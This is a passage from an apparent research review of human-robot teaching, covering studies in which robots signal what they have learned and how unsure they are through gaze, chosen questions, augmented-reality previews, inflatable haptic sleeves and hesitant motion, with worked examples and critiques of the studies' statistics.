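Here s is the situation, a is the action of putting the object in a particular bin, φ is the list of match features, and θ is the list of weights that set how much each feature counts. The function favours the closest bin if all the weight is on distance, and the bin of the same shape if all the weight is on shape. The robot holds a belief b(θ), which gives each set of weights a probability. Working out a reward function from demonstrations is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

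The robot assumes that the teacher usually picks the best bin, but not always:

p(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q is the long-run reward of the action under the weights θ. With a larger β, the robot expects the teacher to choose the best bin more often. At β = 0, it would expect the teacher to choose at random.

When the teacher places an object, the robot multiplies its belief in each set of weights by the probability that those weights gave to the placement. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

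b′(θ) ∝ p(a | s, θ) b(θ)

The glance comes before the placement. The robot averages the probability of each bin over its whole belief, looks at the bin with the highest average, â, and sets the speed of its movement to

v = v_max × Σ p(â | s, θ) b(θ)

(The published formula has another factor for actions that can go wrong, which equals 1 in this task.)

Suppose that only two sorting rules remain:

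| | Belief | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rule B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by belief | | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Bin 1 has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the robot turns its head towards it at 62% of full speed. If the teacher puts the object there, the robot's belief in rule A rises to 0.54/0.62 = 0.87, and it would turn towards bin 1 at 81% of full speed for another object of the same kind. If the teacher chooses bin 2, the belief in rule A falls to about 0.10, and the robot would look at bin 2 the next time, turning at 64% of full speed.

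Turning speed has weaknesses as a signal. With three bins, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 1/3, so the slowest possible turn is a third as fast as the quickest. Speed also doesn't separate doubt about which rule is right from doubt about the bin that remains under each rule. If rules A and B both gave bin 1 a probability of 0.62, the head would turn just as slowly as before, but the placement would teach the robot nothing about which one is right. When the robot looks at the wrong bin, the teacher can already see the error, so speed is most useful when the guess is correct. It can then help the teacher tell a lucky guess from a rule the robot has learned.

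### Simulated teachers

Before they tested people, Huang and colleagues simulated teachers who knew exactly how the robot updates its belief. What these teachers did not know was where the robot had started and which features it could use. They taught learners that differed from what a teacher would expect in one of three ways:

- Biased belief: the learner started with a strong preference for one randomly chosen set of weights.
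- Missing feature: the learner ignored one of the three features that determined the right bin.
- Separate rules for each bin: the learner looked only at the object's own properties. It could learn that large objects go in bin 1, say, but not that objects go in the bin that matches them.

Only the learner with a biased belief could learn the task. The other two had no hypothesis that matched the correct rule.

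One simulated teacher chose examples at random. A second, called iterative, assumed the learner started with no preference among the rules. It revised its estimate of the learner's preferences only when the learner predicted an unexpected bin or moved at an unexpected speed. The second and third teachers both chose the example they expected to improve the learner most.

The third teacher was aware of its own uncertainty. It kept a list of possible learners and used each prediction to judge which one it was facing. With three features, for instance, it considered a normal learner and three learners that each lacked one feature. It began by treating the normal learner as ten times as likely as each of the others, which gives the learner without shape a probability of 1/13, or 8%. Suppose the robot looks at a bin that this learner would choose with probability 0.8 and the others with probability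 0.1. The probability that the robot lacks shape then rises to 40%, and a second glance that is equally telling raises it to 84%. (This leaves out the information in the speed.)

The predictions improved teaching only when the learner had a biased belief, but they helped teachers judge the learner in most cases. Both teachers that tracked the learner overestimated it considerably when they couldn't see its predictions. Seeing them made the uncertainty-aware teacher's estimates nearly perfect, even for learners that could not learn the task. That teacher had a large advantage over a real person, because its list of possible learners always included the true one.

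### The same feedback with three learners

Huang and colleagues then recruited 87 people online. The screen showed three bins surrounded by two rings of objects. Objects on the inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and objects on the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. When people clicked on an object, the program moved it to the correct bin. They could not give a wrong answer, so they taught only by choosing objects and deciding when to stop. Their instructions were to use as few examples as possible.

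In the lesson with feedback, a cartoon learner moved to the bin it predicted and said it thought the object belonged there, so its prediction needed no interpretation. After the program moved the object, the learner said whether it had been wrong.

Each person taught one of three kinds of learner. The first began with a uniform belief, treating all the rules as equally likely. The second was strongly biased toward putting everything in the closest bin, which is right for the inner ring but wrong for the outer one. The third had no shape feature, so it could not learn the outer-ring rule.

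| Learner | Effect of feedback on what it learned | Effect on the accuracy of people's estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform belief | No difference | Better for both rules |
| Biased towards the closest bin | Improvement | No significant change |
| No shape feature | Decline | Better for the outer-ring rule |

Learning here means the average probability the learner gave to the correct bin. People's estimates of learning came from how strongly they agreed that the learner had learned each rule, rescaled to a range of 0 to 1. Agreement is not quite the same as an estimated probability, so the size of the mental model discrepancy is less informative than the change in it.

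Feedback improved people's teaching with one learner and their estimates of what it had learned with the other. With the biased learner, people could see it go to the closest bin whenever they picked an outer-ring object that belonged elsewhere, so they chose more objects from the outer ring. This helped the learner, even though people's final estimates were not significantly more accurate. With the uniform learner, feedback made people more confident, correctly, that it had learned both rules, but the learner did no better. It had no strong bias to correct, and the examples people chose without feedback may already have been good enough.

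Feedback made it much easier for people to tell what the learner did not know. But it did not significantly affect how easy they found it to choose informative examples or to know when to stop, the decisions it was meant to help with.

The p-value for the change in learning (below 0.0001) makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 87 people gave two lessons each, producing 174 final results, but the published test has 1,925 degrees of freedom. The test therefore seems to treat the learner's performance after each example as a separate observation, although results within a lesson are closely related.

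Everyone also taught first without feedback and then with it. Huang and colleagues fixed this order because people who saw the feedback first could have used what it taught them about the learner in the lesson without it. To limit the effect of practice, they gave everyone a practice task and a quiz on the sorting rules beforehand. Practice alone would not easily explain why one learner improved, another stayed the same and the third got worse. But it could have added to the improvement, and a group that taught twice without feedback would have shown by how much.

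### When the robot cannot represent the task

The learner without a shape feature did worse when its teachers could see its predictions. Huang and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the belief update suggests a likely cause. Teachers who saw the learner fail on the outer ring gave it more outer-ring examples. Because the learner could not attribute these examples to shape, it had to treat them as evidence about the features it did have.

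Suppose the learner considers two rules. One gives the closest bin a probability of 0.9 and the other two bins 0.05 each, while the other gives every bin 1/3. The learner starts with equal belief in both. After three inner-ring examples, its belief in the closest-bin rule is 95%, and it gives the correct bin for an inner-ring object a probability of 0.87. Then the teacher shows it two outer-ring objects that go into more distant bins. Neither rule distinguishes between the rings, so the learner's belief in the closest-bin rule falls to 31%, and the probability it gives the correct bin for an inner-ring object falls to 0.51.

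People also gave this learner significantly more examples when they had feedback. Huang and colleagues think people kept trying to teach the outer-ring rule until they realised it was impossible. So the feedback corrected people's overestimate, which could stop someone from relying on a robot that sorts badly, but the lesson got longer and the robot learned less. People were also less happy to teach this learner again.

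A wrong prediction looks the same whether the robot needs another example or has no way to represent the rule. The uncertainty-aware simulated teacher could tell these cases apart because it had information about how each kind of learner would respond. People had to find out by trying, but a statement about features, such as "I cannot tell shapes apart", would have made the difference clear immediately.

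### The guess with and without confidence

One group of people saw the learner move to its predicted bin at a constant speed, which showed its guess but not its confidence. Huang and colleagues call this partial feedback, as opposed to full feedback, in which the speed varies with confidence. They tried partial feedback with only one of the three kinds of learner.

The two versions led to no significant difference in what the learner learned, how many examples people gave or how many of these came from the outer ring. However, people with partial feedback tended to overestimate how well the learner had learned the outer-ring rule, possibly because they assumed it was equally sure of every guess. Speed should prevent this kind of error by showing how close the learner came to choosing another bin, which a correct guess alone does not show.

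With partial feedback, people nevertheless found it easier to know when to stop (p = 0.006), and they were happier to teach that learner again (p = 0.02). Huang and colleagues suggest a constant speed was easier to reason about. If so, the simpler signal made people more comfortable with a less accurate picture of the learner. The comparison seems to have involved only 49 people, so it could have missed a modest benefit of showing the learner's confidence.

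### Half of the people understood the gaze

The last experiment used a PR2, a large two-armed robot with a movable head. Seventeen students, aged 18 to 26, sorted real objects in the same layout. They picked up each object, showed it to the robot, watched the robot turn its head towards a bin, and put the object where it belonged. The robot always began with the bias towards the closest bin, because feedback had helped most with that learner online. As before, everyone first taught without feedback.

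Huang and colleagues did not tell people what the gaze meant, to see whether they would understand it naturally. Nine people realised that it had to do with what the robot believed about the sorting rule. The others thought the robot was looking at the place the object had come from or acknowledging the example. A look at the bin directly in front of the robot resembled a nod. The speed of the robot's head varied with its confidence, but almost nobody noticed the variation.

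The nine people who understood the gaze chose more outer-ring objects with it than without it, and the robot learned more (p = 0.01). They also judged more accurately how well the robot knew the inner-ring rule, though not the outer-ring rule. The other eight showed none of these effects. The gaze did not significantly change the number of examples in either group.

As in the Simon pilot, the researchers sorted people after the lesson by whether they had understood the signal. This design is somewhat safer because it compares each person with their own earlier lesson, so steady differences in teaching skill cancel out. But people who work out what a gaze means may also learn more from a first attempt at teaching, and the study can't rule that out because everyone had the lessons in the same order. Huang and colleagues advise treating the results as trends. Nine of the 17 people understood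 the gaze, so the true share who would understand it could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 77%.

The eight who misread the gaze still said that it helped them tell when to stop (p = 0.036) and what the robot knew (p = 0.049). Their teaching had not improved, so the gaze may have reassured them without giving them useful information. Or they may just have felt more at ease in their second lesson.

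Other research makes the first explanation plausible. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2020) showed 48 people a simulated humanoid robot that watched a virtual coach demonstrate skills such as rowing and boxing. The robot had no learning program, but on a seven-point scale, people rated its ability to learn at 2.1 when it stood still, 4.1 when its gaze followed the coach's movements, 4.9 when it imitated the coach, and 5.6 when it did both. The participants only watched, so the study doesn't show how they would have taught.

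Teachers can respond to such cues too. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) examines 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, scripted behaviour, gaze and responsiveness made the robot appear to adapt, although its model never changed. Teachers still changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing. The PR2's gaze did come from a belief that changed with every example, but a teacher who takes it for attention or a nod cannot tell it from scripted gaze.

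Huang and colleagues write in their introduction that gaze has stronger effects when people know what feedback to expect. The PR2 study doesn't test this directly, since nobody received an explanation of the gaze. Researchers could test it next by explaining the gaze to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

### Showing more of what the robot expects

A glance doesn't show the alternatives the robot is considering. In the example with rules A and B, the robot looks at bin 1 and gives no sign that bin 2 has a probability of 0.31. Augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on the real scene, can show both possibilities.

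In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021), ten people used a joystick to guide a robot arm that was trying to infer their goal, such as the shelf where a cup should go. The robot updated its belief by the same kind of rule as the PR2. A headset displayed a path to each goal the robot had not ruled out. Each path turned from grey to bright orange as its goal became likely and faded out as its goal became unlikely. Everyone also had to play a game on a screen that they could not watch at the same time as the robot, so some people's attention was bound to wander.

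A wristband could call the teacher back to help. It squeezed the wrist when the likely goals required clearly different movements, and vibrated to suggest a direction. While the cup is still far from the shelves, the arm has to move the same way for both, so it hardly matters which shelf the robot favours. Near the shelves the arm has to go up or down, so the wristband squeezes then.

The headset alone did not reduce the time people spent guiding the robot, compared with a screen that showed the robot's belief and text alerts. The headset and wristband together did reduce it, and also raised teaching efficiency, defined as the robot's final belief in the right goal divided by the time spent guiding it. Less time raises this measure by definition, so the gain in efficiency is not independent evidence. Mullen and colleagues had no condition without feedback, so they can't tell whether the headset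 was better than no feedback. Some people also found the headset uncomfortable. Like Belsare and colleagues' robot, this one inferred only a goal for the current task.

Habibian and colleagues include an experiment with a robot that did learn a lasting skill. Twelve people physically corrected a robot arm as it learned to assemble a chair. In one condition, they had only the arm's movements to show them what it had learned. In the others, they also saw markers at the positions it had learned to reach, either on a screen or through a headset. The robot trained several versions of its model and used disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. When the robot was uncertain, the marker on the screen turned from green to red, and people with the headset felt a squeeze from a wristband.

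Without the markers, people misjudged which chair leg the robot was reaching for in 35% of trials, and so corrected the wrong part of the task. They never made this mistake with either display. The arm's positions after the lesson were also more accurate with the displays, and most accurate with the headset and wristband. The researchers varied the order of the conditions, so practice is a less likely explanation for these results than in the PR2 study. But both displays showed the planned positions and the robot's confidence together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two kinds of information.

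A headset does not necessarily make errors easier to spot. Habibian and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Diehl and others in which people judged whether a robot's simulated movements were correct. Participants made as many mistakes with augmented reality as with an ordinary screen, although they preferred augmented reality.

### A preview that the algorithm can use

Recent robots often learn a *policy*, a rule that goes directly from what the robot senses to what it does, without a reward function. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show an operator what such a policy is about to do. A headset displays the gripper's proposed path for the next 1.5 seconds and updates it every half second. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes control before the mistake happens. The preview continues while the operator is in control, and the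 operator hands control back once the proposed path looks acceptable.

The researchers collected five episodes of corrections with the preview and five without it, and used each set to train the robot in two ways. In *behaviour cloning*, the robot learns to copy the operator's corrections. In *preference training*, it also learns to favour each correction over the movement it had proposed from the same position. The table gives the share of 25 attempts that succeeded after training:

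| Task | Cloning, no preview | Cloning, preview | Preference training, no preview | Preference training, preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up a banana | 56% | 56% | 48% | 56% |
| Fold a towel | 48% | 40% | 36% | 68% |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 24% | 28% | 24% | 52% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 16% | 40% |

The preview helped on all four tasks with preference training but brought no consistent benefit with cloning. (The drop for the towel with cloning is only from 12 successes to 10.) This is plausibly because an operator who sees the proposed path and keeps control is rejecting it, whereas an operator without a headset cannot reject a path they have not seen. But preference training was fragile. When Jiang and colleagues combined two episodes with the preview and three without, it succeeded in at most 20% of attempts on any task, while cloning did better than with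 either kind of data alone. They were comparing training methods and did not test how well untrained teachers read the preview.

Unlike the algorithm for Merker and colleagues' robot arm, the PR2's belief update does not account for how people respond to the robot's signal. It uses the bin where the teacher put the object, but not the possibility that the teacher chose that object because the robot had earlier glanced at the wrong bin. A robot that treated the choice of object as a deliberate correction might learn more from each example, but it would also draw false conclusions from teachers like the eight who did not know that the glance was a prediction.

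## Questions that give a false picture of what the robot has learned

The PR2 looked at a bin to show its teacher what it expected. A robot's questions also give its teacher an idea of what it knows, whether or not its designers planned for this. Many robots learn preferences by showing a person two motions and asking which is better. The program picks the pair that should get the most useful answer, but people may take the motions as samples of what the robot has learned so far.

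Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot arm that puts away dishes. It has already learned to stack them, but not how high above the table to carry them. The most informative question compares a path that stays close to the table with one that stays high throughout. The high path never comes down to the stack, so it leaves the dishes in the wrong place. This doesn't matter for learning about height, but it makes the robot look to the person as if it hasn't learned where the dishes go.

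### How the robot predicts what people will think

The robot in this study keeps a belief over reward functions, as the PR2 did. To summarise that belief, the program works out the best motion under each plausible reward function and measures its features, such as carrying height. Each feature's mean describes what the robot would do if it had to act now, and the standard deviation describes how unsure the robot is. The means and standard deviations form a list called z*.

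The program assumes that people read a question in a similar way. They look at the motions in the question Q, notice the mean μ and the spread σ of each feature, and expect these to match what the robot has learned:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

Here z is any state of knowledge the robot might be in, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two lists. The person should conclude that the robot knows about stacking if both motions stack the dishes, and that it is unsure about height if the motions differ in height. The program combines these inferences over the last few questions to get b(z), the probability the person gives to each state.

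The robot then asks the question with the highest value of

I(θ; q | Q) + λ b(z*)

The first term is the information, in bits, that the robot expects to gain about the person's preferences θ from the answer q. The second is the probability that the person will assign to the robot's true state after seeing the question. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much the second term counts.

In the paper's example, the robot has learned a stacking distance (how far the dishes end up from the stack) of 0 with no spread, and a height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. Suppose that it can ask one of two questions:

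| | First path | Second path | Stacking distance: mean, spread | Height: mean, spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question A | On the stack, height 0.2 | Off by 1, height 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3 |
| Question B | On the stack, height 0.2 | On the stack, height 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.35, 0.15 |
| The robot's true state | | | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.3 |

The second path in question B starts high but comes down to the stack, so its average height is only 0.5.

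Suppose also that the person considers only two states and initially thinks them equally likely. One is the true state. In the other, the robot is unsure about both features, and the four numbers are the same as question A's. The squared distance between question A and the true state is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and exp(−0.5) = 0.61. The distance between question A and the other state is 0, and exp(0) = 1. After question A, the person gives the true state a probability of 0.61/1.61 = 0.38. For question B, the two values are 0.96 and 0.58, so the true state gets a probability of 0.62.

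Question A is better at finding out about height, because the paths differ more. Say that the person is equally likely to want low or high paths, and that the answer reflects this preference 95% of the time for question A and 90% for question B. The answers are then worth 0.71 and 0.53 bits. With λ = 0, the robot asks question A. With λ = 1, question A scores 0.71 + 0.38 = 1.09 and question B scores 0.53 + 0.62 = 1.15, so it asks question B. (The calculation assumes that the person judges the paths by height alone. Someone who wants the dishes carried high but also stacked would find question A hard to answer, which would reduce its advantage.)

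Each answer leaves the robot with less to find out, so the first term shrinks and the second has more influence as the lesson goes on. Habibian and colleagues prove that if the person answers consistently, the questions gradually turn into demonstrations of what the robot has learned.

A robot that considered only the second term would have the opposite problem, because its questions could be clear to the person but useless to the robot. The paper illustrates this with two paths that both stack the dishes and both rise and fall, but have the same average height. Choosing between them would not tell the robot whether to carry dishes high or low. (If the program measures height by its average, though, the formula implies that people would take this question as a sign that the robot was sure about height.)

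### Knowing when to stop answering

In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot arm ask questions chosen only for what they revealed. The arm could be unsure about its height, its distance from a ball, and whether to finish above a bowl. After each set of three questions, people rated how well it understood each preference. They correctly rated it as less sure about height when only height was in doubt, and as less sure about both height and distance from the ball when both were in doubt (p < 0.001). The survey did not include other kinds of question for comparison.

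A second survey of 50 people compared questions that varied both uncertain features at once with questions that varied them one at a time. People understood both kinds equally well (p = 0.66), though they had only three features to keep track of.

The researchers then simulated 100 people who each answered 20 questions from a robot arm or a self-driving car. They measured the robot's regret and the gap between what the robot had learned and what the simulated person thought it had learned. The simulated people learned no more about the robot from purely informative questions than from random ones. Purely revealing questions taught the robot about as slowly as random ones. On each measure, the combined method with λ = 1 did about as well as the better of the two. The simulated people also answered "I don't know" slightly less often to its questions than to purely informative ones.

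In simulation, transparency barely slowed the robot's learning. This is plausible because many questions are often nearly as informative as the best one, and some of them also vary only what the robot is unsure of. The result for people's understanding is less impressive, because the simulated people drew their conclusions with the same formula the robot used to choose its questions. Their picture of the robot also didn't improve over the lesson if they remembered only the latest question, though remembering three was enough.

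Two studies with a real robot arm tested the method on people. In the first, ten people each answered eight questions per task from an informative robot and eight from one that used the combined method, across three tasks (stacking dishes, marking a target and sorting objects). People found the combined method's questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused on particular parts of the task. Their ratings of how well the final behaviour matched what they wanted did not differ significantly between the two robots (p = 0.233). This is consistent with equally fast learning, but a study of ten people could miss a moderate loss. The published tests also seem to treat about 80 ratings as separate observations, which makes the positive results look more certain than they are.

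In the second study, ten new people judged what the robot had learned, as a teacher would need to. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, but let it learn the right shelf and how far back to put the cup. After 12 questions from the informative robot, people gave ratings near the middle of the scale for all three. With the combined method, they recognised that the robot had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup (p < 0.001).

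In the stacking task, people could stop whenever they thought the robot was ready, up to a limit of 12 questions. The robot typically reached the required standard after two to four questions, but people who taught the informative robot never felt confident enough to stop and answered all 12. With the combined method, they stopped after about six. People who taught the robot Simon had struggled to interpret what it meant when its spoken questions stopped. Here the questions continued, but both options looked increasingly like the motion the person wanted.

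This is some of the clearest evidence that transparency can save a teacher work, although it comes from only ten people and one task. People still answered two to four more questions than the robot needed. The saving also depends on the comparison, and the study did not test a simpler remedy, such as an informative robot that performs its best current motion after every few questions.

Some people in the studies did not know how to answer when one motion had the right height but the wrong stacking and the other had the reverse. Habibian and colleagues had expected them to choose based on whichever feature mattered more to them. They suggest that a question should vary only one feature if it is meant to gather information, but can vary several if it is meant to reveal what the robot has learned.

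The robot also never checks its guess about what the person has concluded, so it would act the same way with a teacher who ignored its motions. The 2023 review by Habibian and colleagues lists measuring people's understanding in real time as an open problem.

### Adding a sentence to the question

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) build on their earlier study, in which a robot arm named the feature it was unsure of and asked for another demonstration. In the new study, the robot instead asks people to choose between two motions. Before each question, it names the feature it is unsure of and asks people to focus on it.

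The program sorts the features into those that the earlier demonstrations taught well, those they taught poorly and those that don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the rest have almost no weight. Most of its remaining uncertainty then concerns the poorly taught features, so searching for the most informative question leads it to motions that differ in them. In simulation, this raised the robot's score by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a standard method.

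Twelve people then taught a simulated arm to carry a mug of coffee with the sorted features, the added sentence, both or neither. Each addition significantly improved what the robot learned from ten questions, and using both worked better than using either alone. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002), made their purpose clearer (p = 0.026) and reduced workload (p = 0.002). However, people did not significantly prefer the versions with it. One person was unsure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others.

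As in the earlier study, naming the feature may have helped partly because the algorithm assumed that people's answers depended on that feature alone. The researchers again made sure that the robot always named the right feature.

In the simulations, narrowing people's attention for too long harmed the robot's learning. When only one feature was in doubt, the robot with the added sentence learned quickly at first and then got worse. If people judge only the distance to the laptop, their answers give no evidence of how much that distance matters compared with, say, keeping the mug upright. The program put more and more weight on the named feature and less on the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction once the robot has resolved its main uncertainty, but they have not yet tested this with people.

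### Telling people what they do not know yet

A question that reveals what the robot has learned must also get information from the teacher. A robot can avoid this compromise by stating separately what it has learned, as in the study by Mirenzi and Admoni, who call the work on revealing questions the closest to their own. Their robot also shows two options, such as two ways to lay a table, but marks the one it already rates as better. The teacher then decides what to teach next.

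Their program estimates what the teacher thinks the learner knows. From the statements that fit the learner's belief, it picks the one that should correct that estimate the most. A teacher who already knows that the cup goes to the right of the plate gains nothing from hearing it again, even if it is the best summary of what the learner believes.

With human teachers, these tailored statements clearly beat plain summaries only in the final result, which also reflected lessons from a simulated second teacher. When people's own teaching was measured separately, by how much regret it removed, tailored statements beat no statements by 0.24 standard deviations but were not significantly better than summaries (a difference of 0.07, p = 0.476). So the study gives better evidence that telling people something helps than that tailoring it to them does.

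Tailoring made a much larger difference in an experiment on plans. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, consider a robot that meets someone in a warehouse corridor and has to explain what it is doing. (The paper appeared online in November 2025, but its newest reference dates from 2021, so the experiment may be several years older.) The robot begins with whatever would most help the listener tell its plan from the alternatives, instead of reciting the plan from first step to last as robots usually do.

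The program lists the plans that the listener might consider possible and scores each statement o by

log P(o | the real plan) − log (average of P(o | plan) over all the possible plans)

If every possible plan passes through the central corridor, "I will navigate to the central corridor" is equally likely under all of them and scores 0. If the listener thinks each of three exits is equally likely, "I will exit from the bottom door" scores log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A false statement has probability 0 under the real plan, so its score is minus infinity and the robot never makes it.

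In one of the study's examples, the robot had to collect a blue cube and a red circle and leave by the bottom door. When the statements followed the order of the plan, the cube first came up in the fourth statement and the circle in the seventh. With the new method, the first three statements named the circle, the cube and the door.

Ten people worked through 12 such scenarios. At each step, they saw a map of the warehouse and one more statement, then picked the robot's goal from three possibilities. With the informative order, they were right 85% of the time after seeing a fifth of the plan, or about two statements. To do as well, they needed about half of the plan in reverse order and almost all of it in plan order. The informative order led to correct answers significantly earlier than plan order (p = 0.0014) and reverse order (p = 0.04).

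Reciting the plan backwards did fairly well because the last steps usually reveal the goal, which largely determines the rest of the plan. In tests on six standard sets of planning problems, the reverse order revealed as much as the informative order for roughly the first tenth of the plan.

The experiment measured only whether people could identify the goal. Someone who needs to know whether the robot will block the corridor would wait longest for the steps that the program classifies as obvious. The method also depends on a good list of what the listener thinks is possible, which was easy to provide here because the researchers had explained the warehouse to everyone in detail. The robot's plan was already fixed, so we can't tell from the study whether the same approach would help people to teach.

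### Feeling where the robot is unsure

The 2023 review by Habibian and colleagues distinguishes between implicit and explicit ways for a robot to communicate its learning. Communication is implicit when people draw conclusions from the robot's behaviour during the lesson, including its questions. It is explicit when the robot extracts a separate signal from what it has learned and displays it. Implicit communication need not be visual. For example, the wearer of one leg exoskeleton in the review can feel how it is adapting as it tries out different gaits and asks which is best.

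A robot can also signal its uncertainty explicitly through touch. A person who teaches a robot arm by guiding it through a movement already has their hands on the arm and their eyes on the task. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Shailly and colleagues, 2021) describes a sleeve of plastic air pouches wrapped around the arm. The pouches inflated where the robot was unsure what to do and deflated where it was confident. The pressure rose in proportion to the uncertainty, from 1 to 3 pounds per square inch (psi).

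The researchers first tested how small a difference in pressure people could feel. Ten people, with the display hidden behind a curtain, felt two pressures one after the other and said which was higher. On average, a pressure had to differ from 2 psi by 0.228 psi, or 11.4%, for people to judge it correctly three times out of four. This threshold ranged from 4.9% to 22.2% across people. If the average percentage applied throughout the range, about ten such steps would fit between 1 and 3 psi. But people find it harder to recognise a level on its own than to compare two, so a teacher could probably use fewer.

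In the teaching experiment, ten people guided an industrial arm through three tidying tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a ball in a basket. The researchers had trained the robot on five expert demonstrations of each task, but cut out either the beginning or the end. People guided the arm through the whole task once to find the missing part, then taught only that part. They did this with the sleeve, a flat version of it on the table, and a screen that showed the uncertainty as a percentage.

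| With the sleeve, compared with | The screen | The flat display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent on the second demonstration | Shorter | Shorter |
| Share of that demonstration spent on the missing part | No significant difference (p = 0.287) | Higher |
| Reduction in the robot's uncertainty | Larger | Larger |

People did not find the missing part significantly better by touch than by reading a number. The researchers think the sleeve helped because people didn't have to stop and look up. When people used the screen, their pauses became part of the demonstrations, which made the demonstrations worse examples to learn from. If that is right, the benefit came from where the signal was rather than from a better understanding of the robot.

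Another weakness is that the study measured learning by how much the robot's uncertainty fell. The Tetris study showed that uncertainty can fall without any improvement in skill. The study did not measure how well the retrained robot did the tasks, and it did not include a condition without any display. Some people also doubted the signal when it appeared early in the movement. One asked, "How can a robot be confused at the beginning?"

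### Three signals on one arm

A single pressure shows when the robot is unsure, but not what it is unsure about. Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022), in *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, therefore used three separate pressures, one for each feature of the task. They compared two layouts. In the spread-out layout, each signal had its own place along the arm. In the compact layout, three narrow rings sat side by side, and this set was repeated along the arm so that people could feel all the signals wherever they held it.

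Ten people first tested both layouts on a table. One of the three pressures was 2.75 psi and the other two were 2 psi, a gap more than three times the average detectable difference. People found the higher pressure in 96.25% of trials with the signals spread out and 92.71% with them close together, compared with 33% for guessing. They answered faster with the compact layout, taking 12.1 seconds instead of 15.1. The test shows that people can reliably pick out one of three signals if the difference is large, but not whether they could read three different levels at once.

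Another 12 people then guided a robot arm through a mock welding task. At different stages, they had to pay particular attention to the arm's height, distance from the table's edge or angle. Everyone first gave a demonstration without feedback, then one with each layout and one with a screen. The researchers measured how much closer each later demonstration came to the ideal movement.

The spread-out layout, which people had read more accurately on the table, was worse for teaching. Demonstrations improved significantly less with it than with the compact layout (p < 0.01), because people had to keep moving their hands along the arm to find the signals. Eight people preferred the compact layout, four preferred the screen, and nobody preferred the spread-out layout. Testing how well people read a signal when they have nothing else to do may therefore favour the wrong design.

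The compact layout was also faster than the screen, but the demonstrations were about equally good (p = 0.769). According to the paper's abstract, both the single and the triple signal led to better demonstrations than visual feedback did, but for the triple signal the results support only the gain in speed. Practice may also account for some of the improvement with every display, because the demonstration without feedback always came first.

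Later research has made haptic displays more adaptable. *A Modular Haptic Display with Reconfigurable Signals for Personalized Information Transfer* (Alvarez Valdivia, Christie and colleagues, 2025) describes inflatable finger rings that can signal through pressure, the frequency of pulses or the size of the area that inflates. An algorithm recommends the combination that should give a particular person the most information. Thirteen people tested the rings and made fewer errors with the recommended display. It was not always the one they liked best, so designers who let people choose may give them a signal they read less well.

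Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*, use wristbands to tell people who control a robot remotely about its state. The wristbands use a few abstract patterns to confirm that a step has worked or warn of an exception, whereas most such systems try to reproduce the feel of what the robot's hand is touching. The rings and the wristbands give instructions or report on the task in progress, so neither study tests whether the new signals would help someone teach a robot.

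## Hesitant movement and visual displays: can people read degrees of doubt?

A graded signal, like the air pressure in the sleeve around the robot arm, is more useful than a plain sign of doubt only if people can tell the degrees apart. Simon's shrug looked the same at every level of doubt. The PR2's head turned more slowly when the robot was less sure, but almost nobody noticed.

Studies of such signals measure three things. The first is whether people recognise the signal, for instance by describing a halting robot as unsure. The second is whether they judge the degree of doubt correctly, so that a robot with 60% confidence seems less sure than one with 90%. The third is whether the signal leads them to give help where the robot needs it most. Most experiments on hesitant movement have tested only recognition.

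### Pauses make a robot look unsure

People hesitate visibly when two of them reach for the same object. *Dance2Hesitate* (Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Moon and others recorded such movements, extracted a typical acceleration pattern, and had a robot arm reproduce it when it and a person reached for the same object. Viewers could recognise the hesitation. However, *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues, 2024) points out that this kind of hesitation expresses doubt about who may take the object rather than about what the robot knows.

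Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, varied the timing of a robot arm's movement while keeping its path constant. The arm carried a cup from a table to a handover point. When 61 people described it in their own words, many called it careful, cautious or hesitant. Another 40 people then rated fast and slow versions, with and without a pause. The pause made the robot seem much less confident and also less competent. Slowing the whole movement had a smaller effect on apparent confidence and no clear effect on apparent competence, but it made the cup look heavier.

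A pause may therefore be a clearer sign of doubt than slowness, which people can attribute to the load. Where the robot slows down also matters. In a further experiment with 40 people, more changes of speed generally made the robot seem less confident, but a movement that started fast and ended slowly did best of the patterns tested. People often thought the robot was slowing down to hand over the cup smoothly.

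Zhou and colleagues also proposed a model of why pauses suggest doubt. The observer assumes that the robot gathers information as it moves, sees best when it stands still, and tries to keep this cost low:

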